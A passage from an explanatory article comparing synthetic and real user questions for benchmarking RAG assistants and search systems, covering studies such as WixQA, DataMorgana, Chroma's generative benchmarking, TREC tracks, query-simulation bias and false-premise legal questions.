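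Hussain and Nielbo's headline comparison is less convincing. They say that synthetic queries suggest over 90 percent of searches need a language model's help, compared with 27.8 percent for real queries. The figure for real queries is the share for which the hybrid search found nothing. The figure for synthetic queries seems to come from the share for which the methods using a language model found something, which was 93 to 95 percent. On the keyword version, HyDE found something for 32.9 percentage points more queries than the hybrid search did, so the hybrid search must have found nothing for about 40 percent. Measured the same way, the gap would be much smaller, at about 40 percent for synthetic queries and 27.8 percent for real ones.

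A test on synthetic questions can identify the better retriever but understate its advantage. In *WixQA*, Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025) published 200 real support queries from customers of the website builder Wix, with answers written by its support experts. They also had GPT-4o write one question for each of the 6,221 articles in Wix's help centre. They measured context recall, a judge's rating of how much of the information in the reference answer the retrieved text contains. On the customers' queries, E5, which searches by meaning, scored 0.81, and the keyword method BM25 scored 0.72 to 0.73. On the synthetic questions, both scored between 0.95 and 0.97. E5 was still slightly ahead, but a developer who saw only the synthetic results could reasonably conclude that the choice of retriever hardly mattered.

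One reason is that 27 percent of the customers' queries needed more than one article to answer, while every synthetic question came from a single article.

### When the answering model changed

The second Pegasystems experiment kept the retriever fixed and compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, all since replaced by newer models. The models' rankings on human and synthetic questions differed substantially. Tau was low or negative for several combinations of collection and measure, so a model that ranked well on one kind of question could rank badly on the other.

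Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the users' questions can be answered in different styles. One Launchpad user asked, "What is a query in data connection?" A model could reply with a definition, a set of instructions or an explanation of when to use one. The reference answer is a single sentence, so a longer reply shares fewer words with it, even if many users would prefer that reply. By contrast, GPT-4o's question about which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a film festival in 2009 has one right answer, and any competent model that finds the passage will give much the same reply.

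Synthetic questions also tend to share wording with the passage and the reference answer, which rewards models that stay close to the source. In the retriever experiment, every system used GPT-4o mini, so differences in style could not affect the ranking much.

This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. The rankings also differed on faithfulness and answer relevance, which are scored without a reference answer, so differences between the reference answers can't be the whole cause. GPT-4o may have benefited from having written the synthetic questions. The scoring rules could also matter. Models were instructed to decline a question if the retrieved text did not answer it, and a declined question scored zero on the other measures. A cautious model would therefore lose more marks on vague questions than on specific ones.

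Some of the disagreement may be noise. With five systems, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2. The sales ranking had only four systems because the Llama model was no longer available. If two models are close, another 94 users' questions could easily put them in a different order. Without significance tests, we can't tell how much is chance, but splitting the human questions in half and comparing the two rankings would give some idea.

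The Wix scores show a similar pattern, although Cohen and colleagues did not set out to compare rankings. For the "factuality" scores in the table, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how much of the reference answer's essential information each reply contained.

| Answering model | Customers' queries, BM25 | Customers' queries, E5 | Synthetic questions, BM25 | Synthetic questions, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
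| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With the E5 retriever, Claude came second on customers' queries and last on synthetic questions, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.33. GPT-4o came first in every column, but it also wrote the synthetic questions and judged all the answers. The synthetic-question scores are too close for the order below GPT-4o to mean much. On customers' queries, the models are nine to eleven points apart and rank in the same order with both retrievers.

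Systems also scored lower on the human benchmarks than on the synthetic ones throughout the Pegasystems experiments, as most models did on the two reading tests. A builder could use synthetic questions to decide how many chunks to retrieve, but should compare answering models on users' questions and shouldn't treat the synthetic score as a forecast of the score on those questions.

### What passages leave out

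Questions written from passages cover what the documents contain. The procedure gives the question writer no information about which subjects people ask about, how often, or what they want to know that the documents don't mention.

About a third of the articles in Wix's help centre describe features that Wix does not support and let customers vote for them. GPT-4o wrote one question per article, so about a third of the synthetic questions concern such features. That share depends only on how many of these articles Wix has published, so it may not match how often customers ask about the features.

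Kucia and Gawlik sorted both sets of questions for the Warsaw chatbot into the same categories, which they had based on the students' questions.

| Topic | Share of students' questions | Share of synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | none |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Writing more synthetic questions mostly increased the number of documents covered rather than the number of topics. A random sample of 165 synthetic questions already covered 93 percent of the categories in the full set. The students' questions that had a source page drew on only 53 pages in total.

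Peter van der Putten of Pegasystems, one of the researchers on the assistant study, says in Blocks and Files' *Synthetic data could help when it comes to evaluating RAGs, researchers find* (2025) that hand-made reference sets often have poor coverage because they take so much work. Synthetic sets can also have poor coverage. The 100 synthetic sales questions came from 20 of nearly 30,000 documents, and each of the 20 had to be at least 500 words long, which excluded shorter documents.

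The types of question can be as unbalanced as the topics. *Know Your RAG* (Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used a simple published prompt to have Llama 3 70B write questions. The same model then classified 95 percent of them as asking for a single fact. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the model tended to overuse this label, but the imbalance is clear.

The mix of question types also affects how a builder would tune a retriever. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues varied the weight a hybrid search gave to matching words, from 0 to 1. On a collection of news articles, a weight of 0.5 worked best for single-fact questions, 0.2 for questions asking for a summary, and 1 for questions that required reasoning. A builder who tuned on a benchmark made up almost entirely of single-fact questions would choose 0.5, whatever kinds of questions users asked.

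### DataMorgana: choosing the mix in advance

*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Technology Innovation Institute that lets a benchmark's builder specify the mix of questions and users. The builder describes types of question and types of user in ordinary language and can give each one a probability. For a medical collection, the users might be patients, doctors, clinical researchers and public health officials.

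For each new question, the program draws one user type and one option from each classification of questions. The standard classifications cover four things:

- whether the question asks for a fact or an open-ended answer;
- whether the user first gives some personal background;
- whether it is a natural question or a search query, and whether it is short or long;
- whether it borrows the document's wording.

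These options make 32 combinations. The program puts the chosen descriptions and a randomly selected document in a prompt, and a language model writes three candidate question-answer pairs. A filter removes pairs that don't fit the descriptions or aren't faithful to the document, and the program picks one of the rest.

Filice and colleagues compared the results with questions from a plain prompt, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both. Biomedical experts wrote the human questions about medicine for a dataset, while those about Wikipedia were real user queries. In the table, "repeated phrases" is the share of questions containing a four-word sequence that also appears in another question, and "similarity" is the average closeness in meaning between pairs of questions. Lower figures mean more variety on both measures.

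| | Plain prompt | DataMorgana | Human questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, repeated phrases | 92.0% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, similarity | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.182 |
| Wikipedia, repeated phrases | 53.3% | 14.0% | 35.7% |
| Wikipedia, similarity | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

The question types reduced repetition more than the user types did. Without the question types, 90.8 percent of the medical questions contained repeated phrases, compared with 40.1 percent without the user types. This may be partly because there were 32 combinations of question types and only four types of user.

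DataMorgana produces more varied questions than a plain prompt does, but more varied questions are not necessarily more like users' questions. On Wikipedia, its questions repeated phrases less than half as often as real users' did, yet they were closer to one another in meaning. Filice and colleagues also warn that technical vocabulary raises scores on their diversity measures. A set written only for simulated experts scored as more diverse than one written only for simulated non-experts. They did not test whether systems rank the same way on DataMorgana's questions as on users'.

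The probabilities are the builder's own estimate of what Filice and colleagues call the "expected traffic". Sometimes nobody has better information. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes how the organisers of a competition for RAG systems used DataMorgana to write the test questions from general web pages. They chose seven classifications of questions and four types of user (novice, expert, researcher and journalist). This is a sensible way to test a range of abilities, but it provides no information about the users of any particular assistant.

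*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool from the data company Scale AI, measures coverage by grouping the concepts in a document collection and checking which groups have no questions. The researchers found that existing question sets left 31 to 59 percent of the groups untested. CoverSynth spreads questions across documents, types of user and purposes, and adds questions that the documents can't answer.

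But its score for covering user types is highest when each type gets the same number of questions. Suppose students send 90 percent of a chatbot's questions and staff send 10 percent. A benchmark with those proportions would score 0.47 out of 1, while one split evenly would score 1. An even split is useful for finding weaknesses that affect a small group of users, but it gives the wrong weights for estimating how often the chatbot will help the next person who uses it.

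### Chroma: imitating queries that users have sent

*Generative Benchmarking*, by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, describes a method guided by real queries from Chroma, which sells a database for AI search. The researchers tested the method with Weights & Biases, a developer of machine-learning tools whose assistant answers technical questions about its products.

The method first removes documents that users are unlikely to ask about, such as an article about a start-up's fundraising. A person labelled 250 documents as suitable or unsuitable, and the team revised the instructions for a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until its verdicts matched 75.2 percent of the labels, up from 46 percent. The judge then cut the collection from 13,319 documents to 8,490. The team measured agreement on the same 250 documents it had used to revise the instructions, so agreement may be lower on the rest.

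Next, Claude wrote one query for each remaining document. Its prompt included a description of the assistant, examples of real queries and an instruction to match their style. Hong and colleagues then compared these queries with real ones by testing four embedding models on both sets. Embedding models turn text into numbers so that a retriever can search by meaning. The models were scored on Recall@10, which works like Hit@5 but counts the first ten results, and NDCG@10, which also gives more credit when the right document is nearer the top.

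| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, synthetic | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

Recall is fairly close on the synthetic and real queries, and the models rank in the same order. On NDCG, the synthetic scores are 5 to 12 points too high, and the bottom two models change places. Hong and colleagues play this down because those two models' scores are close, but they are close only on the synthetic queries. On real queries, the Jina model leads the other by about six points on NDCG and seven on recall.

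The models ranked in a similar order but scored higher on queries generated from a plain prompt, without the description or the examples. In this test, the extra guidance mainly brought the scores closer to those on real queries. The evidence comes from one company's assistant and from Chroma, which published the code but has an interest in the result as a vendor.

The comparison also leaves out queries that the documents can't answer. Hong and colleagues checked 693 real queries by hand and excluded from the scores the 133 (19 percent) for which they found no matching document. These may be the most useful queries in the log for Weights & Biases, because they show which pages the company still needs to write.

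### Why the shares matter

A benchmark's overall score is an average over types of question, weighted by how common each type is:

overall score = sum over types of (share of questions × accuracy on that type).

Suppose assistant A correctly answers 90 percent of simple lookups but only 50 percent of questions that need an explanation, while assistant B correctly answers 80 percent and 70 percent. If 95 percent of the questions are lookups, A scores 88 percent overall and B scores 79.5. If half are lookups, A scores 70 percent and B scores 75. The two score the same when lookups make up two-thirds of the questions. DataMorgana can produce either mix, but the builder has to know whether the share of lookups among her users' questions is above or below two-thirds.

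Chroma's method produces queries closer to users' style, but it doesn't show how often users ask about each topic either. Claude sees examples of how people write queries, and the filter removes some subjects entirely, but every remaining document gets one query. Hong and colleagues gave more weight to common topics when they scored the real queries, which they could do only because they had more than 2,000 queries from the assistant's log.

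A rough estimate of the shares takes far fewer queries. In a random sample of 100, a type that makes up 30 percent of traffic will usually account for between 21 and 39 percent. That is too imprecise for rare types, but it would have shown that class schedules come up far more often in Warsaw students' queries than in the synthetic questions. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 queries from intended users before launch and comparing their topics, length and sources with those of the synthetic set.

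Giving each topic its correct share of the questions would not make the scores match. Even after adjusting for topic, the Warsaw retrievers did significantly worse on students' questions than on synthetic ones, and their scores were lower in six of the seven largest topics found in both sets.

Van der Putten points out in *AI Lab*, a post on Pega's forum, that a team with good questions from real users and checked answers will probably want to add them to the assistant's documents straight away. That helps the next user who asks the same thing, but it makes those questions less suitable for testing how the assistant handles new ones.

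## Search queries written by models and by people

The workplace experiments compared only four or five systems at a time, while search engine research often compares dozens on the same test. In two of these larger tests, the systems ranked in much the same order on synthetic queries as on people's queries. But models tend to write queries containing terms that most people would learn only from the search results.

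### How researchers compare search engines

Researchers compare search engines on a test collection, which consists of documents, a fixed set of queries, and relevance judgments that record how well a document answers a query. Every system runs the same queries on the same documents, and a program uses the judgments to score the results.

Many test collections come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, run every year by the US standards institute NIST. In its 2023 Deep Learning track, systems searched 138 million passages from web pages. Nobody could read them all for each query, so NIST's assessors judged passages that systems had ranked in their top ten, a method called pooling. They graded a passage 3 if it contained the exact answer, 2 if the answer was unclear or buried, 1 if the passage was related but didn't answer the query, and 0 if it was irrelevant. Passages outside the pool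 have no grade, and most measures treat them as irrelevant.

The track's main measure was NDCG@10, the position-weighted score also used in the Chroma test. A common version is

NDCG@10 = (sum of grade / log₂(position + 1) over the top ten) / (the same sum for the best possible order).

Suppose only two passages are relevant to a query, with grades of 3 and 2. A system that ranks them first and third gets 3/1 + 2/2 = 4. The best order would put them first and second, which gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 ≈ 4.26. The system's NDCG is therefore 4/4.26, or about 0.94.

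### The early case for synthetic queries

In *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe how they added synthetic queries to the 2023 test. The real queries came from users of Microsoft's search engine Bing. A filter had kept only those that a short passage might answer, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of English queries. It was meant to exclude requests such as "youtube" and "buy xbox live".

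For the synthetic queries, the organisers drew 1,000 passages at random and had GPT-4 rate how well each made sense on its own. They discarded the low-rated passages and had GPT-4 and a version of T5, a much smaller model from Google, write queries for the rest. The T5 version had been trained on earlier Bing queries. NIST's assessors then rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages.

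| Source of the queries | Given to assessors | Kept | Average length in words | Passages graded 1 or higher, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing users | 147 | 51 | 5.76 | 120 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 18 | 10.72 | 78 |
| T5 | 48 | 13 | 5.69 | 72 |

T5's queries are as short as the real ones because the organisers selected them to match the lengths of real queries from the year before. GPT-4's are almost twice as long. Its prompt included an instruction to consider whether only the given passage could answer the query. This instruction encourages specific wording and may also explain why fewer passages were relevant.

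In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Hossein Rahmani and four colleagues used these queries to make the early case for synthetic ones. They ranked 31 systems on the 51 real queries and again on the 31 synthetic ones, with human judgments for both. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.8151, which means that about 43 of the 465 pairs of systems were ordered differently. Craswell and colleagues give a slightly higher tau of 0.8487 for the same track.

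This is much stronger evidence than a similar tau from four systems, but agreement was fairly easy to reach. The 35 passage-ranking entries came from only five research groups, and their NDCG scores on the whole test ranged from 0.24 to 0.70. Almost any reasonable set of queries would separate the best systems from the worst, so the high tau is little help in choosing between two good systems with similar scores.

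People also chose which synthetic queries to use, so the result applies only to model-written queries that a person has vetted. Craswell and colleagues note that this vetting took human effort, though the assessors rejected real queries at about the same rate as GPT-4's.

The choice of judgments mattered far more than the choice of queries. When GPT-4 judged the passages for the synthetic queries, tau was 0.8568, so its judgments did not make the ranking worse. But tau fell to 0.157 when *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* counted only the passage from which the model had written the query as relevant. The assessors had found about 40 passages per synthetic query that contained at least some answer, so a system that returned all the others but missed the original would have scored zero.

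Many synthetic benchmarks for RAG systems score retrievers this way, with one correct source per question. The problem should be smaller in a company's document collection, where fewer pages repeat the same facts than on the web. But it may still occur, and a builder can check by having someone read the top few results for a sample of questions.

### A larger test two years later

The 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track at TREC used many more synthetic queries. A tip-of-the-tongue query describes something whose name the searcher can't remember. Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track*, compared 32 entries on queries from three sources:

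- 172 real posts from a website where people ask for help identifying films;
- 150 descriptions by NIST assessors, who saw a picture of a film, celebrity or landmark that they recognised but could not name;
- 300 posts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which received a summary of a Wikipedia article and had to pretend that they half remembered its subject.

The synthetic posts don't read much like the real ones. In one real post, someone tries to identify a black-and-white comedy in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle, and signs off with "Thanks and regards". GPT-4o's post about a French cheese describes a stone cottage, a crackling fire and an aroma "like a hug from a long-lost friend". The real posts were all about films, while the synthetic ones covered 50 kinds of things, including clouds and cheeses.

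Even so, synthetic queries were the better substitute for real ones in this test. Tau between the rankings from real and synthetic queries was 0.847, compared with 0.703 for real posts and the assessors' descriptions, even though people had written both of those. Arguello and colleagues found that the assessors' set contained more queries that most systems answered easily, which may partly explain the lower agreement. As in 2023, a wide range of scores (from 0 to 0.68) made agreement easier, but this was true of all three comparisons.

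### GPT-4 as query writer and as judge

Even though the rankings agree well, systems that use the same model as the test could still have an advantage. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2023 collection to look for this advantage in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. Their team included four of the five researchers behind the 2024 result.

They first compared vocabulary. The word "what" made up 7.1 percent of the words in real queries and 3.7 percent in synthetic ones, which they take as a sign that real users prefer direct, factual questions. Much of that gap arises because the synthetic queries are longer. Real queries use "what" about 0.41 times each and synthetic ones 0.32 times, a small difference for 82 queries. The contrast is clearer for "how", with 0.25 uses per real query and 0.10 per synthetic one. It is also clearer for "the", with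 0.14 and 0.48, because people leave out words that a search engine doesn't need.

They then used a regression to separate the effect of GPT-4's queries from the effect of its judgments. The data were 5,740 scores, one for each combination of 35 systems, 82 queries and two judges (the human assessors and GPT-4). MAP, the second measure in the table, reflects how early a system ranks all the relevant passages.

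| Estimated effect on a system's score | NDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges the passages | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Extra effect of GPT-4's judging on systems that use GPT models | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| Extra effect of GPT-4's judging on systems that use both GPT and T5 | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.027 |

The first row shows the effect for traditional systems. This effect varies with query length and other features, so it isn't a simple average. GPT-4 was clearly more lenient than the human assessors. Its grades were 0.28 higher on average, mainly because it called passages "related" that the assessors considered irrelevant. This leniency need not change the ranking of systems if it benefits all of them.

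A preference for systems built on GPT models would change the ranking, but the evidence for such a preference is weaker. GPT-4's judgments gave these systems a small extra advantage on MAP but no significant one on NDCG. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost a little on MAP. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is biased towards systems similar to itself, which the results support on MAP but not on NDCG.

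The regression doesn't test whether GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based systems, because it has no term for that combination. Rahmani and colleagues rely on plots for this claim. Craswell and colleagues had seen the same slight advantage in the same data but found no clear evidence of bias. The estimated effect of GPT-4's queries on scores in general is also less certain than its tiny p-value would suggest, because it is based on only 18 queries and the regression treats the 35 systems' scores on each query as separate evidence of how hard such queries are.

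The two accounts also disagree about T5's queries, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as easier than real ones and Craswell and colleagues found harder. With 13 queries, the result could depend on the measure or on a few unusual queries.

### Different words can find the same documents

Real queries rarely come with a record of what the person knew beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether a synthetic query is realistic. UQV100, a collection that Bailey, Moffat and colleagues presented in 2016, includes 100 short stories that provide this background by describing why someone is searching. In one, "you" have long dreamed of a fishing holiday in Maryland but think you may need a licence. Crowdsourcing workers read the stories and typed the first query they would try. The 263 workers supplied 10,835 queries, of which 5,764 were distinct after spelling correction.

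Bailey and colleagues collected 53 different queries for the Maryland story. The most common was "maryland fishing license", which 14 people typed, but others wrote whole questions, such as "is a fishing license needed in maryland". The people who wrote these queries were not planning to fish, so the queries don't count as real user queries.

Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, gave the same stories to GPT-3.5. It reproduced between 10 and 19 percent of the human queries, depending on its settings and on how loosely a match was defined. The two sets of queries overlapped more in the documents they found, with the overlap between relevant documents reaching 71.1 percent when the top 100 results for each query were counted. The top-ten results for the human queries still contained about twice as many different documents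 as those for the GPT-3.5 queries. This was partly because there were more human queries, but the human total also grew faster as queries were added one at a time.

### The "curse of knowledge"

People who know something often find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, looked for a similar effect in queries written by models. In one UQV100 story, a friend who visited the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak is worried about their health. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

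Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is the human illness linked to mad cow disease, and prions are the misfolded proteins that cause it. Many people would learn those names from the results of their first search. The model's query may find excellent documents, but it is not much like what this searcher would type.

Ma and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek write queries for all 100 stories, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. After removing duplicates, they had 77,004 queries. A program broke each query into concepts, meaning words or short phrases, and sorted them by where a searcher could have got them:

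1. If the concept appears in the story, the searcher already knew it.
2. If at least 10 percent of the human workers used it for that story, it is common among people.
3. If fewer workers used it, it is rare but human. One example is the word "affect" in the mad cow queries.
4. If it is a very general term and fits none of the first three groups, the program ignores it.
5. If it is prominent in the relevant documents, it is an answer-side concept, one the searcher would probably meet only in the results.

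Anything left over goes into a residual group. The third step distinguishes this method from a simple vocabulary comparison, because an unusual word doesn't count against a model if even one person used it.

Answer-side concepts made up 7.40 percent of all concepts, excluding general terms, and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The 7.40 percent average includes two prompts that deliberately showed the models text or terms from relevant documents, to check that the method would detect them. The three prompts that gave the models only the story had rates of 5.60 to 6.84 percent, which are better estimates of what an ordinary benchmark would contain.

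The topic mattered much more than the model. Rates ranged from zero for some topics to 17.2 percent for another. Newer models were not necessarily better, since 71.9 percent of GPT-4.1's queries contained no answer-side concepts, compared with 62.6 percent of GPT-5.4's.

### How many of these concepts really came from the answer?

The program can only infer what a searcher would know, so Ma and colleagues had three people review 220 of the concepts it had flagged. The reviewers saw the story, the query and the concept, and decided how a member of the public could have learned about the concept. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

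| Reviewers' verdict | Concepts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requires research | 100 | 45.5% |
| Known from personal experience | 50 | 22.7% |
| Common knowledge | 49 | 22.3% |
| Already in the story | 21 | 9.5% |

Ma and colleagues report a precision of 68.2 percent, which combines the first two rows. They argue that a concept known only from personal experience is also suspicious, because most searchers would not think to put it in their first query. On the stricter definition, precision was 45.5 percent, below the 50 percent threshold they had set in advance. If the sample is typical, the 7.40 percent would fall to about 5 percent on the looser definition and 3.4 percent on the stricter one.

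The rate also depends on the program's settings. To count as prominent, a concept had to be among the 200 most distinctive terms in the relevant documents. Counting only the top ten terms cut the rate from 6.2 to 1.9 percent, so the program is more useful for finding suspicious queries than for measuring exactly how common they are.

Language models could not replace the human reviewers. Of the concepts that people said required research, six models classified 16 to 32 percent as common knowledge. The models agreed with one another far more than with the people, so asking several of them would not have corrected the mistake. A benchmark builder who asks a model whether a query sounds like an ordinary person wrote it faces the same problem.

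### Prompts helped a little and selection helped more

With a plain prompt, 33.5 percent of the models' queries contained at least one answer-side concept. When Ma and colleagues told the models to avoid terms that the story didn't support, and gave an example, the figure fell to 20.7 percent. Telling the models to write as experts raised it to 41.5 percent. These queries were longer, so a smaller share of their concepts came from the answer side, even though more of the queries contained at least one.

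Selecting queries afterwards worked much better. For each topic, Ma and colleagues took the several hundred queries from the three story-only prompts and chose those with the fewest answer-side concepts. In 99 of the 100 topics, the chosen queries contained no such concepts. For the last topic, they got the same result by giving the models a list of concepts to avoid and having them write new queries.

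About two-thirds of the queries had no flagged concepts to begin with, so five candidates per topic were enough to find a clean query for 95 percent of topics. The same program chose the queries and measured the result, so any concept it couldn't detect remained. A second version that extracted phrases differently confirmed the result, but it used the same test of prominence in the documents.

The larger obstacle is that the method needs many human queries and a set of judged documents for every topic. A builder who had those would have much less reason to use synthetic queries. She could use the method to find which prompts and topics cause trouble in a collection like UQV100, then apply those findings elsewhere.

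Selection also made the queries less effective, lowering average NDCG from 0.176 for randomly chosen queries to 0.157 for the clean ones. Requiring the chosen queries to use concepts common among the human workers raised it to 0.174.

### Why the effect on overall scores is small

Answer-side concepts explained very little of the difference in scores between model-written and human queries, although Ma and colleagues had expected them to help explain it. In a regression that already accounted for the prompt and the query's length, the share of answer-side concepts explained a further 1.2 percent of the variation in NDCG. The figure was below 2 percent for every search method tested.

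The scores themselves differed a good deal. The search method in the table is BM25, and bpref measures whether relevant documents rank above irrelevant ones, ignoring unjudged documents.

| Who wrote the queries | NDCG@10 | Share of top-ten results with a judgment | bpref |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.203 | 91% | 0.169 |
| Models told to avoid unsupported terms | 0.180 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Models with a plain prompt | 0.161 | 59% | 0.213 |
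| Models told to write as experts | 0.140 | 47% | 0.214 |

People's queries score highest on NDCG and lowest on bpref, mainly because UQV100's judgments cover documents that the human queries had found. Model-written queries use different words and find other documents, which NDCG counts as irrelevant because nobody has judged them. The bpref scores don't prove that the models' queries were better, since people's queries also scored higher on that measure when a neural model reordered the results. The 2023 TREC track avoided this problem by having assessors also judge the results of the synthetic queries. A builder who adds synthetic queries to an old collection needs new judgments for the documents they find.

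Answer-side concepts made search easier for the queries that contained them. When Ma and colleagues deleted these concepts from 14,755 queries, average NDCG fell by 0.066, more than when they deleted the same number of other words. It fell from 0.165 to 0.117 for queries with one such concept, and from 0.208 to 0.116 for those with two or more. But only about a third of the queries from the story-only prompts contained any, and adding one to a query that had none slightly lowered its score. The effects therefore largely disappear in an overall average.

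### How a ranking can survive unrealistic queries

A query can be unlike anything a user would type and still put search systems in the right order, because a ranking depends on the differences between systems. Suppose three keyword search engines score 0.50, 0.42 and 0.35 on a person's wording of the question about mad cow disease. The model's wording uses medical terms that appear in the best documents, so the scores rise to 0.65, 0.58 and 0.49, and the ranking stays the same.

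The ranking can change if the unrealistic words help one system more than another. Suppose the best document says "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease" throughout and never mentions mad cows. A system that searches by meaning may connect the two and find the document from the person's query, while a keyword system misses it. Both systems find it from the model's query, which already uses the document's term, so the better system no longer scores higher. The two kinds of search scored almost the same on the Wix help centre's synthetic questions, possibly for a similar reason.

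Ma and colleagues' regression doesn't show how often this happens, because it explains systems' scores, not their order. They compared rankings only for three keyword-based systems, one topic at a time. The average tau was 0.49 for queries from the prompt that discouraged unsupported terms and 0.31 for the experts' queries. Rankings of three systems on a single topic are noisy, so these low values don't contradict the much higher ones from TREC. The TREC comparisons averaged over many topics and included a wider range of systems, but nobody measured how many of their synthetic queries contained answer-side concepts.

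Developers can test the search systems they are comparing by writing each of a few dozen queries twice, once with the technical term and once with a description that someone who didn't know the term might use. If one system's score drops much more than the others' on the second version, a ranking based on synthetic queries probably places it too high. The risk is greatest where users' words differ from those in the documents, as in medicine or in law, where clients often don't know the legal name of their problem.

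## False-premise questions, and why synthetic legal benchmarks contain so few

A client who doesn't know the legal name of a problem may also be wrong about the law. Under the invented rule used earlier, a company must answer a request for personal data within one month, but it may take two more months over a complex request if it announces the extension within the first month. A former gym member might write, "My gym told me in week six that my request is complex, so it gets two extra months. What date do I have to wait until?"

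An assistant that accepts the member's assumption adds three months to the date of the request and gives the resulting date as the deadline. The arithmetic is right, but the advice is wrong because the gym announced the extension too late. A good answer tells the member this and says that the gym's reply is already overdue.

Refusing to answer is a third possibility. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) discusses the question of why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. In fact, she joined the majority. If a system declines to discuss the decision without a case citation, its reply contains nothing false, but the paper still counts it as a failure because it doesn't correct the false premise.

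### Why a passage seldom leads to a false premise

When a model has to write a question that a passage answers, it normally takes the question's assumptions from the passage too, so they are true. Given the rule above, it might write, "By when must a company announce an extension?" Writing the gym member's question would require imagining someone who had heard about the two extra months but not the condition attached to them.

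Answerability filters then remove many of the exceptions. The member asks for a date to wait until, and the passage supports no such date, so a filter that requires a direct answer may discard the question. Datasets of real queries seem to lose false-premise questions in the same way. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found false premises in fewer than 5 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a widely used set of search queries, and they suspect aggressive filtering is the reason. They also examined 48 questions about research papers that the papers could not answer, and a quarter of these had false premises. Removing unanswerable questions from a benchmark therefore removes false-premise questions too.

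ClaimRAG-LAW, a legal benchmark written by GPT-4, explicitly asked for false-premise questions, but only 13 of its 317 questions are of that type. GPT-4 could skip the category for any passage, and a legal expert could later reject or reclassify a question. The published counts date from after that review, so we can't tell which step reduced the number more. The text also had to fully support every answer, which probably reduced the number further, because statutes rarely list what they do not require. But a model can create a false premise by contradicting almost any rule it is given, so benchmark builders who want more of these questions can generate them.

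### What 13 questions can support

Suppose a system answers all 13 correctly. If its true failure rate on such questions is p, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − p)¹³. The exact 95 percent interval extends to the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5 percent:

(1 − p)¹³ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.247.

A system with a perfect score could therefore still fail as many as one such question in four. The upper limit is 37 percent for the eight English questions alone and 52 percent for the five French ones. If the system fails three of the 13, the interval runs from 5 to 54 percent. These limits account only for chance and assume that the 13 are a random sample of the false-premise questions that matter, which is a generous assumption because one model wrote them from two laws.

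Comparing two systems on 13 questions is no easier. Only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell them apart. If the first system answers all 13 correctly and the second misses five, all five of those questions favor the first. Two equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided on five such questions 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25 percent of the time by chance. The second system would have to miss six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The follow-up study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, treats its results for false-premise questions as preliminary.

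At a weight of 4.1 percent, false-premise questions also have little effect on the total score. A builder who expects more of them from her users can reweight the scores, as she would for any other type of question. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, use a weight of 13 percent, their estimate of how common such questions are among those people ask chatbots. Suppose assistant A scores 80 percent on ordinary questions and 20 percent on false-premise ones, while assistant B scores 77 and 80 percent. With a 4.1 percent weight, A leads by 77.5 to 77.1 percent overall, but with a 13 percent weight, B leads by 77.4 to 72.2 percent.

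| Assumed share of false premises | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1%, as in ClaimRAG-LAW | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| 13% | 72.2 | 77.4 |
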